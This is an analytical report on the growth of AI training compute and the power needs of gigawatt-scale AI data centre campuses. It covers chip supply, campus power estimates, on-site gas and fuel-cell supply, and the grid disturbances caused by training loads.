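Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods make training six times as efficient each year, so a developer that only wanted to match last year's model could do so with a sixth of the compute. Until 2025, the leading developers instead combined better methods with larger training runs. Compute grew 4.2 times a year, which, multiplied by the sixfold gain from methods, increased effective compute 25 times a year. Methods account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms somewhat higher,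 at perhaps 60 or 80% of overall progress.

The balance may be shifting further from larger training runs towards better methods. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. If methods improved twice as fast, the gain from them would rise from 6-fold to 36-fold a year, and effective compute would grow faster than the earlier 25-fold rate even if training runs stayed the same size.

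A developer that can keep its old pace of progress without larger training runs may still want them to compete with rivals, who find or copy many of the same methods, and because some methods work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If many real methods behave this way, a developer that stops enlarging its runs also loses part of the gain from better methods.

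The Jevons paradox occurs when cheaper use of a resource raises total consumption. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies it to AI because total spending has risen as compute has become cheaper. This supports forecasts of total power more than forecasts of power for a single training run. After a sixfold efficiency gain, a developer could use the same compute, at the same cost, to train one much stronger model or six models as good as the last one.

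More efficient training methods would clearly shrink runs if something other than money limited how capable a model could be. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Under a fixed loss limit, every improvement in pretraining methods would reduce the compute a developer could usefully put into pretraining. The developer could still expand reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

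### Other uses for the same chips

Serving users competes with training for chips. Demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while supply is growing only 3- to 4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When chips are this scarce, a training run costs a developer the revenue the chips could have earned from users, as well as their rental price. But revenue from users also pays for new chips, so the demand that delays training runs now may make them larger over several years.

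Research staff are using more compute too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year, so this growth must slow soon.

Experiments and final training runs partly complement each other. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as resulting from investment in compute. On their assumptions, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, and slower compute growth slows progress both directly and through algorithms. Their model rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves software without more compute, a loop close to what McCandlish expects. Even if Whitfill and colleagues are right, the compute could go to thousands of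 small experiments instead of one large run.

Regulation or an agreement between developers could also shift compute away from training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of a developer's compute. In its example, a developer starts at 64%, and cutting that to 15% would offset about one year of growth at 4.2 times a year. The cut would not necessarily shrink the largest training run, because the developer could cut experiments first.

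### The limit from world chip supply

The global supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading developers' compute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the factor at about 6 in 2023. They add that any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA's sales through July 2026 included no Rubin chips, and Broadcom doubled the compute of its TPU shipments in one quarter.

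Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is faster than sales have grown. The stock can't keep growing faster than sales indefinitely. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including roughly 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, and its growth rate will then approach 2.5 times a year.

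OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world's total only until they use most of it. If their combined compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 80% between mid-2029 and late 2030. If the world's compute grows only 2.5 times a year, their share reaches 80% during 2028. The starting share is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold were already running. Google and Meta also want more compute for their own models, which would make the three companies reach the limit sooner.

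Leading developers could keep increasing their training compute fourfold a year after that only if the whole industry grew as fast. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present US economy. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Financing is already tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

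A limit on a developer's total compute would not immediately limit its largest training run. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 6% of that. If the largest run grew 4.2 times a year and the developer's total compute only 2.5 times, the run would reach half of the total in about four years. Chip supply alone is therefore unlikely to hold growth in the largest run to 2.5 times a year before 2030, although developers may choose not to devote so much of their compute to one model.

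### Two growth rates to 2030

The table shows how power demand depends on the growth rate of training compute. Both scenarios start from Grok 3's estimated 110 MW at the beginning of 2025 and assume that energy efficiency improves by 42% a year and runs get 15% longer each year. Power grows 2.57 times a year if compute grows 4.2 times a year, and 1.53 times if compute grows 2.5 times, the rate at which chip sales are growing.

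| Start of year | Compute grows 4.2× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.11 GW | 0.11 GW | none |
| 2026 | 0.28 GW | 0.17 GW | 0.11 GW |
| 2027 | 0.73 GW | 0.26 GW | 0.47 GW |
| 2028 | 1.9 GW | 0.4 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 2029 | 4.8 GW | 0.6 GW | 4.2 GW |
| 2030 | 12.4 GW | 0.9 GW | 11.5 GW |

From EPRI's baseline of 80 MW, the largest training run of 2030 would need 9.0 GW in the faster scenario and 0.7 GW in the slower one. The faster scenario's run would need as much power as OpenAI hopes to have for all purposes in 2027, while the slower scenario's would fit on a campus that already exists. The two results would differ by the same factor of 13 for any starting run, as long as both scenarios share the same assumptions about efficiency and duration.

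The highest public estimate for a completed run is the 300 MW upper bound for Grok 4, which is closer to the slower path's 260 MW at the start of 2027 than to the faster path's 730 MW. Nesov's guess of 330 to 650 MW for Anthropic's January 2027 run falls between the two paths. Growth could also change speed. If training compute followed the faster path until 2027 and then slowed to 2.5 times a year, a run in 2030 would need 2.6 GW. If it followed the slower path until 2027 and then sped up to 4.2 times a year, the run would need 4.4 GW, just above the bottom of EPRI's range.

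## Gigawatt AI campuses built and announced, and where their power comes from

At the end of November 2026, two AI campuses each had more than 1 GW of IT power, and at least five more are due to reach that size by the end of 2028. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for eight of the largest campuses. Stargate is OpenAI's data center programme with Oracle and SoftBank, and Fairwater is Microsoft's name for its largest AI sites.

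| Campus | Operating IT power | Planned IT power | Users | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW (November 2026) | 1,531 MW (February 2027) | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | Gas turbines, with a grid link to follow |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW (October 2026) | 1,925 MW (March 2028) | Anthropic | Grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW (November 2026) | 824 MW (complete) | OpenAI | Grid and on-site gas |
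| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW (November 2026) | 1,022 MW (July 2028) | Meta | Grid, on-site gas and batteries |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW (June 2026) | 636 MW (complete) | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Grid |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW (April 2026) | 2,263 MW (May 2028) | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Grid |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | none | 2,064 MW (December 2029) | Meta | New gas plants built by the utility |
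| Stargate New Mexico | none | 1,750 MW (December 2028) | OpenAI | On-site fuel cells |

Together, the eight campuses operate about 4.8 GW and would have 12 GW when complete. Facility power is 20 to 40% higher.

### How outsiders estimate a campus's power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then calculates

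IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model's estimate of cooling capacity was 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 MW.

Most checks are less exact. Where Epoch had another reference value, such as a chip count, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch once mistook the condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. It now estimates the first building there at 369 MW.

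Chip counts are more reliable when a company discloses them. SpaceX's S-1, its filing to sell shares to the public, lists three phases of Colossus 2 with 210, 220 and over 400 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 946 MW. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) compares this total with two estimates from imagery, which suggest that in June 2026 the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW.

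Air quality permits list a site's backup generators and any gas turbines. They are most useful for estimating power at Amazon sites, because Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling equipment visible to satellites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) bases its planned figure of 1,925 MW on a permit application for the last 14 buildings, which implies 2.3 GW of facility power for the whole campus. Dividing 2.3 GW by 1.2, Epoch's default peak PUE for Amazon, gives about 1,920 MW of IT power.

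Epoch's estimates are typically within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, a margin wide enough to change the order of the biggest sites. That range is 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle and 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2. Estimates for Abilene are better supported. Six sources put its facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW, or about 1.18 GW for all eight buildings.

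The date when a building starts operating is often harder to establish than its size. Epoch assumes that a building opens about five months after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Several "operating" figures in the table are therefore forecasts whose date has passed:

- New Carlisle's last two buildings account for 127 MW. Epoch dated their opening to October from the usual construction time, and its latest high-resolution image is from June.
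- At Abilene, Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates the opening of the other two from the pace of an earlier building.
- Prometheus had 471 MW on 31 August, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026). The 676 MW was a forecast for 30 November, which Epoch published at the beginning of October.

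Such forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's facility power at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked complete. Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operating, which fits only two buildings, and the newsletter edition gives 0.3 GW instead. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had the computing capacity of 760,000 H100s, a world record. By October it had lowered its estimate for the same period to 419,000 because many of the site's buildings were still waiting for their power plants.

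Infrared drone video helped determine the Prometheus figure. On 31 August, turbines with about 69% of the capacity of one of the site's gas plants were running, and the roof vents were warm on four of the six buildings that the plant supplies. Both observations suggest that about two thirds of that part of the site was operating.

### The two figures for Colossus 2

Epoch AI's 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2 dates from June. Epoch still used it in a 6 November ranking that put New Carlisle first, but by 30 November it had raised the estimate to 1,246 MW, which makes Colossus 2 the largest known AI data center.

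Epoch doesn't explain the change, but it looks like an expansion rather than a correction. Epoch's estimate of the site's computing capacity rose by 363,000 H100-equivalents along with the 300 MW, which is about 1,210 per megawatt. Epoch had forecast almost the same ratio for the site's third building, which was due to add 585 MW by February 2027. About half of that building would account for the increase. Epoch may have seen evidence that part of it opened early, or may have revised the schedule.

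### Five forecasts for July 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. The table compares that forecast with Epoch's later estimates. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.4 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites. For Abilene, it is 147 MW per building.

| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, end of July 2026 | Facility power, end of July 2026 | When it passed 1 GW of facility power |
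|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW | 1,090 MW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | by June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 MW | 760 MW | not at its present planned size |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW | 440 MW | expected in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW | 590 MW | about November 2026 |

Two of the five sites had passed 1 GW of facility power by the end of July, and none had passed 1 GW of IT power. By the end of November, three had passed 1 GW of facility power and two had passed 1 GW of IT power. A different PUE would not change the July result for any site, but the error in Epoch's IT power estimates could.

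The forecast was closer for the group as a whole. The five campuses had about 4.2 GW of facility power in July, while Epoch had expected roughly 5 GW or more. The three that have reached a gigawatt did so two to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch called a borderline case in 2025, would have only 890 MW when finished, even at a PUE of 1.4.

The gap between announced and built capacity was larger at xAI's Colossus 2. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the site was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power in January and 490 MW in April.

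Colossus 2 was still the fastest of these projects. It reached a gigawatt of facility power less than 16 months after land clearing began, though it started next to an existing building. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29. These times are approximate because, as Epoch AI notes, a site may already be well past a gigawatt when new evidence shows that it has reached that level.

### The record for a single site

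Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months. Colossus 2 would keep up with that trend for a few more months. Starting from 1,246 MW in November 2026, the trend gives 1,530 MW in February 2027, almost exactly what Epoch projects for Colossus 2.

After that, the sites now under construction fall behind the trend. The trend would reach 4.3 GW in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin is due to take the record with 2.3 GW. By the end of 2028 the trend would reach 7 GW, three times the capacity of the largest campus Epoch expects to be finished by then. If nothing larger opens first, the record will grow 1.8-fold between November 2026 and May 2028, compared with 3.5-fold on the trend.

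Epoch's list probably omits some campuses that will exist in 2028, because it includes a planned site only once construction has started. A company that breaks ground in early 2027 could have a gigawatt running by mid-2028 if it builds as fast as SpaceX did. But matching the trend would require a campus of more than 4 GW by then, over three times the size of Colossus 2 today.

Revisions to existing plans have mostly meant less power or later dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power in Wisconsin by late 2027. Microsoft has since changed the design, and the estimate in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) corresponds to about 2.7 GW in May 2028.

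Hyperion's expected opening has slipped because of its power supply. Epoch AI originally expected the first phase to open in January 2028. Satellite images from September 2026 show three buildings complete and most of the others well advanced, but Epoch's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) now assumes that none will operate until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy expects to finish two gas plants next to the campus. Epoch estimates 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 by dividing the plants' combined 1,508 MW by 1.35. The estimate is therefore based mainly on the power supply, and it assumes that the campus can use the plants' full output.

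Growth in the number of large campuses looks more certain than growth in the size of the largest. Two campuses already exceed 1 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico, Hyperion and Prometheus to do so by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes a seventh campus, of 1,400 MW, 20 km from Abilene. Together the seven would have 11 GW, but none would exceed 2.3 GW.

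### Four ways to supply a campus

**Grid connection.** Fairwater Wisconsin relies on the utility grid. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand there in 2026. This is more than three times the roughly 440 MW of facility power that Epoch estimates the site has today, and well above the 880 MW expected in February 2027. The finished campus would need another 1.2 GW beyond MISO's plan.

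New Carlisle also depends on the grid. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* contrasts both projects with Colossus 2, whose owner built its own supply.

**Temporary on-site gas power.** SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, first powered Colossus 2 with mobile gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from May 2026. The civil rights group NAACP and two environmental law groups had sued in April, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. When the NAACP asked for an emergency shutdown, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

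The company has since agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*. A permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, which received its air permit in March 2026, will replace them.

The permanent plant is too small to run the whole campus. At the default PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 GW of facility power now and will need about 2.1 GW when complete. Without another source, removing the temporary turbines would leave the campus about 0.5 GW short now and 0.9 GW short once complete.

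A grid connection could close the gap. On 29 November 2026, Musk wrote that a new link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility for the region, would provide almost a gigawatt more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation from TVA, whose board had approved a request for "more than 100 MW" in August. The company has to build the lines and transformers itself and has not published a schedule. If TVA supplied only 100 MW, the campus would have a total of 1.3 GW. That is enough for about 930 MW of IT power, slightly less than it had in June 2026.

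Stargate New Mexico is due to get up to 2.45 GW of Bloom solid-oxide fuel cells, which will generate electricity on site from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Cleanview classes the campus as off-grid and found no public plan to connect it to the grid later.

An isolated site needs spare generators because it can't draw on the grid when some fail. The 1,750 MW estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) leaves no spare capacity, since at Epoch's default PUE of 1.4 it would require the full 2.45 GW. The usable IT power may therefore be lower, unless cooling takes less power than that PUE implies. The December 2028 date is also uncertain. A stormwater permit gives the end of 2027 for related construction work, and Epoch added a year because no building had a finished roof in June 2026.

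Prometheus uses a mix of power sources, including batteries. The campus combines ordinary data center buildings, space rented from other companies and weatherproof tents, spread across a business park. Its first 368 MW was operating before the site's new gas plants, so that power presumably comes from the grid. Two plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, each supply six of the first 12 tents, and each set of six can't start operating until its plant is ready.

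Cleanview counted 45 battery containers at each plant. If they are the model that Meta uses at another Ohio data center, the batteries at each plant can deliver about 86 MW. At Socrates South, they could briefly replace more than 40% of the plant's 200 MW turbine capacity after a failure. They could also absorb some of the rapid power swings that training causes.

The gas plants took less time to build than many grid upgrades, but they still delayed the campus. Meta applied to the Ohio Power Siting Board for Socrates South in early 2025 and received approval that June. The tents looked structurally complete in May 2026, and the drone first recorded four of them operating in August.

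### Proposals of 5 to 10 GW

Several announced campuses are much larger than anything under construction. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes an expansion of Hyperion to 5 GW of IT power, well over twice what Epoch projects for 2029. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports that the full project would need ten gas plants with more than 7 GW of capacity.

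The two cost figures probably cover different things. Epoch estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility connections and the rest is for computing equipment. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost $190 billion in total, or $60 billion without the computing equipment.

The largest proposal with a signed customer is the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Headlines in August 2026 gave its size as 10 GW. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from the developer's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, gives the same total and lists OpenAI as the customer for 8 GW of IT power. The 8 GW and 10 GW figures are consistent if cooling and losses add 25% to the IT power.

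OpenAI has signed the lease, but it will pay only for completed capacity, starting when that capacity is available to rent. According to the OpenAI announcement, the project still depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the data center. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) records a groundbreaking ceremony in March, five months before OpenAI signed.

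NVIDIA is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option to cover the other 3.75 GW. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, cites a report that NVIDIA could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes that sum as a guarantee of the site's remaining value, payable only if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent. The guarantee should make it easier for SB Energy to borrow.

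Most of the power supply is at a much earlier stage. The first 800 MW, due in 2028, will mainly use the existing network of the utility AEP. SB Energy has also agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to the Department of Energy. The other 90% of the campus depends largely on new gas plants with at least 9.2 GW of capacity, estimated to cost $33 billion. SB Energy states in its IPO filing, quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*, that nobody has yet financed, built or contracted for these plants. They also still need permits, and a different SoftBank affiliate is developing them.

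The schedule would also require faster construction than any AI campus has achieved. OpenAI (2026) expects the build-out to run through 2032, so going from 0.8 GW at the end of 2028 to 8 GW four years later would mean adding 1.8 GW of IT power a year. Colossus 2, the fastest-growing site so far, added about 1 GW in the 13 months to November 2026.

SpaceX is seeking approval for a campus of up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, that Musk named Colossus 3 in November 2026. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December, and that Arizona's attorney general has asked it to wait. State environmental, water and geological agencies must also review the application.

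SpaceX would also need energy service agreements with two electricity cooperatives, and the state's utility regulator would have to approve the agreements. The local radio station KJZZ reported that the campus would run on gas turbines until the larger cooperative could generate 6 GW. SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, but no regulator has approved how the costs would be divided.

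The reported $50 billion may cover only the land, buildings and utility connections, not the computers. At a PUE of 1.4, 6 GW of facility power would support 4.3 GW of IT power. By Epoch's estimates, a site that size would cost about $51 billion without computing equipment, which would add another $111 billion. If the $50 billion was meant to include computers, it would pay for only about 1.3 GW of IT power, roughly the size of Colossus 2 today.

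## Why several gigawatts are hard to supply at one site

Companies have proposed AI campuses of 5 to 10 GW, but none under construction is due to exceed 2.3 GW of IT power. Few places have several gigawatts of generation and transmission to spare. The surrounding grid also has to stay stable when a campus's demand changes suddenly, which can happen every few seconds during training.

### Spare capacity at power plants and on transmission lines

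Utilities build the US grid for peak demand, so many power plants are idle most of the time. Epoch AI listed 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the country that each had roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, based on their unused capacity in 2024. Rock Springs in Maryland has the most, 779 MW, because it runs only at local peaks and produces about 2% of what it could in a year.

Together, the 23 plants have about 10 GW of spare capacity, but they are far apart. The pair with the most spare capacity within about 10 km of each other is near Chicago and has 947 MW to spare. A 5 GW campus would need the spare capacity of the nine largest plants, which are spread from Illinois to New Jersey and Georgia.

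These annual averages also overstate what a campus could rely on. Rock Springs runs when the local grid is short of power, and a data center that operates around the clock needs power in those hours too. The data center would have to use less power during those hours or switch to another source.

A campus can also draw on distant plants, but transmission lines limit how much power they can deliver. The highest-capacity corridors in the US, with two 765 kV circuits, carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. If a fault disconnected one circuit, the other could carry perhaps half that power, and a 5 GW campus that depended on the corridor would have to shed 30 to 40% of its load. More capacity is technically possible, since some direct-current lines abroad carry over 10 GW.

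New long-distance transmission lines take about ten years to build, according to Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. One line between Kansas and Indiana has stalled for over a decade because some of the 1,700 landowners along its route won't agree to it. Even without a new long-distance line, a request to connect 200 MW or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI.

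### What an off-grid plant needs

A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. In late 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Plans for Stargate New Mexico now include up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, and Colossus 2, with an estimated 1.2 GW of IT power, already runs mainly on gas turbines. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 are fully off-grid.

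An isolated plant needs more capacity than the campus draws, because generating units break down and need maintenance. Suppose a campus needs 2 GW of facility power at all times, and each unit is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the plant has n units and needs m of them, it falls short whenever more than n − m are out:

chance of a shortage = sum of C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k) for every k above n − m

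C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. The table gives the results for two sizes of unit.

| Unit size | Units needed | Units installed | Installed capacity | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 20 | 22 | 2.2 GW | 830 |
| 100 MW | 20 | 26 | 2.6 GW | 2 |
| 400 MW | 5 | 7 | 2.8 GW | 33 |
| 400 MW | 5 | 8 | 3.2 GW | 3 |

To limit shortfalls to two or three hours a year, the campus needs 30% more capacity than its load if it uses the small units and 60% more if it uses the large ones. Small units also make each failure easier to absorb. If one of 26 units sharing the load stops, the others have to raise their output by 4%, compared with 14% if one of eight stops.

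Even 2.6 GW is probably too little, because gas turbines produce less power in hot weather, when cooling uses the most. If the turbines lose 10% of their output, the plant needs about 29 small units, or 2.9 GW of capacity. The calculation also leaves out failures that stop every unit at once, such as an interruption in the gas supply.

Generating 2 GW at 50% efficiency takes about 9 million cubic metres of natural gas a day. Simpler turbines, which are quicker to install but only about 38% efficient, would need 12 million. A site can't easily store enough gas to last long at that rate, so it needs a large pipeline and preferably a second source.

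A gas plant would be expensive but affordable for a campus of this size, adding roughly a fifth to the cost. Bye cites an estimate of $3.5 billion per gigawatt for a gas plant, so 2.6 to 3.2 GW would cost $9 billion to $11 billion. The campus would cost about $54 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and a PUE of 1.4.

Construction time is a greater obstacle. Florida's 3.6 GW West County Energy Center took five years from its permit to completion, and the US has built only one other gas plant of similar size in the past 25 years. Few companies make large turbines, so a buyer who orders late may wait years for delivery. Smaller mobile units can arrive sooner, but they need air permits too, as the lawsuit over Colossus 2's turbines shows.

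The alternatives to gas are slow to build or intermittent. The newest US nuclear reactor, Vogtle 4 in Georgia, took 11 years to build. Solar and wind farms are quicker to build, but a campus that relied on them would need batteries. At the $115 per kilowatt-hour that Bye gives, ten hours of storage for 5 GW would cost about $5.8 billion before installation. That is small compared with the price of the campus, but ten hours of storage would not cover several days of weak wind and sun.

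### When a campus disconnects

Generation on a grid has to match demand at every moment, so operators have long kept reserves for the sudden loss of their largest generator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids. Its *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) recommends that operators plan for their most severe loss of load in the same way.

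On 22 July 2026, PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, had its largest such loss so far. A mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service in Northern Virginia. The grid's protection equipment isolated the fault correctly, but data centers reacted to the voltage disturbance by switching 2,970 MW of load to their backup generators. Losing that load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of about 3,800 MW.

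The grid handled the event well. Frequency rose from the normal 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz, according to PJM (2026), and operators restored the balance within nine minutes; the standard allows 30. But this event was larger than the two previous ones of its kind, in July 2024 and February 2025, which involved about 1,500 MW each.

The Texas grid is smaller and has less room for sudden losses of load. ERCOT, its operator, estimates that the grid can lose at most 3,200 MW of load at once and keep its frequency stable. ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that are each still below this limit but could exceed it if they ran at their full approved capacity. Losing the full load of one 5 GW campus at once would also exceed it.

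Data centers could prevent many of these losses by staying connected through short disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) proposes these minimum ride-through times.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | no limit |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
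| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A grid usually clears a fault within a fraction of a second, so a data center that met these requirements would stay connected through most faults. Changing protection settings may solve much of the problem. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms that disconnected too readily, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

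Binding rules for data centers are not yet in force. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) concludes that existing standards are inadequate for these loads. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven actions for grid companies, such as testing new data centers at full load and installing devices that record faults. The companies had to report their progress by August but face no penalty for not taking the actions.

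The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. The draft would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM does not expect NERC's ride-through requirements until 2027.

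Ride-through rules also don't cover a failed training run. If an error stops the job, the servers stay connected but their power draw falls to near idle within moments. On a campus that devotes several gigawatts to one run, this could remove as much load as the July event without any fault on the grid.

### Power swings during normal training

A training run's power demand also varies even when nothing goes wrong, because its chips all pause together to exchange results or, less often, to save a copy of the model. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that in real training jobs a chip's power can fall from near its maximum almost to idle during these pauses. In a large job, this adds up to swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts.

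Power plants can't follow such swings. A generator can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. The automatic system that adjusts power plants' output to match demand also works on a scale of minutes, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

The rhythm of the swings matters as well as their size. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and a load that varies at one of those frequencies can make the oscillation grow. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (Hz). They list three ranges of natural frequency:

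- Below about 1 Hz, distant regions of the grid can oscillate against each other over long transmission lines.
- Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring power plants or units within one plant can do the same.
- From about 7 Hz to over 100 Hz, the shafts of turbines can twist back and forth, which may eventually break them.

The frequencies of the measured power swings overlap the two lower ranges. Choukse and colleagues also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but by their figures the lowest shaft frequency is more than twice the highest frequency they measured. The risk to shafts therefore depends on faster swings, which a different training job might produce.

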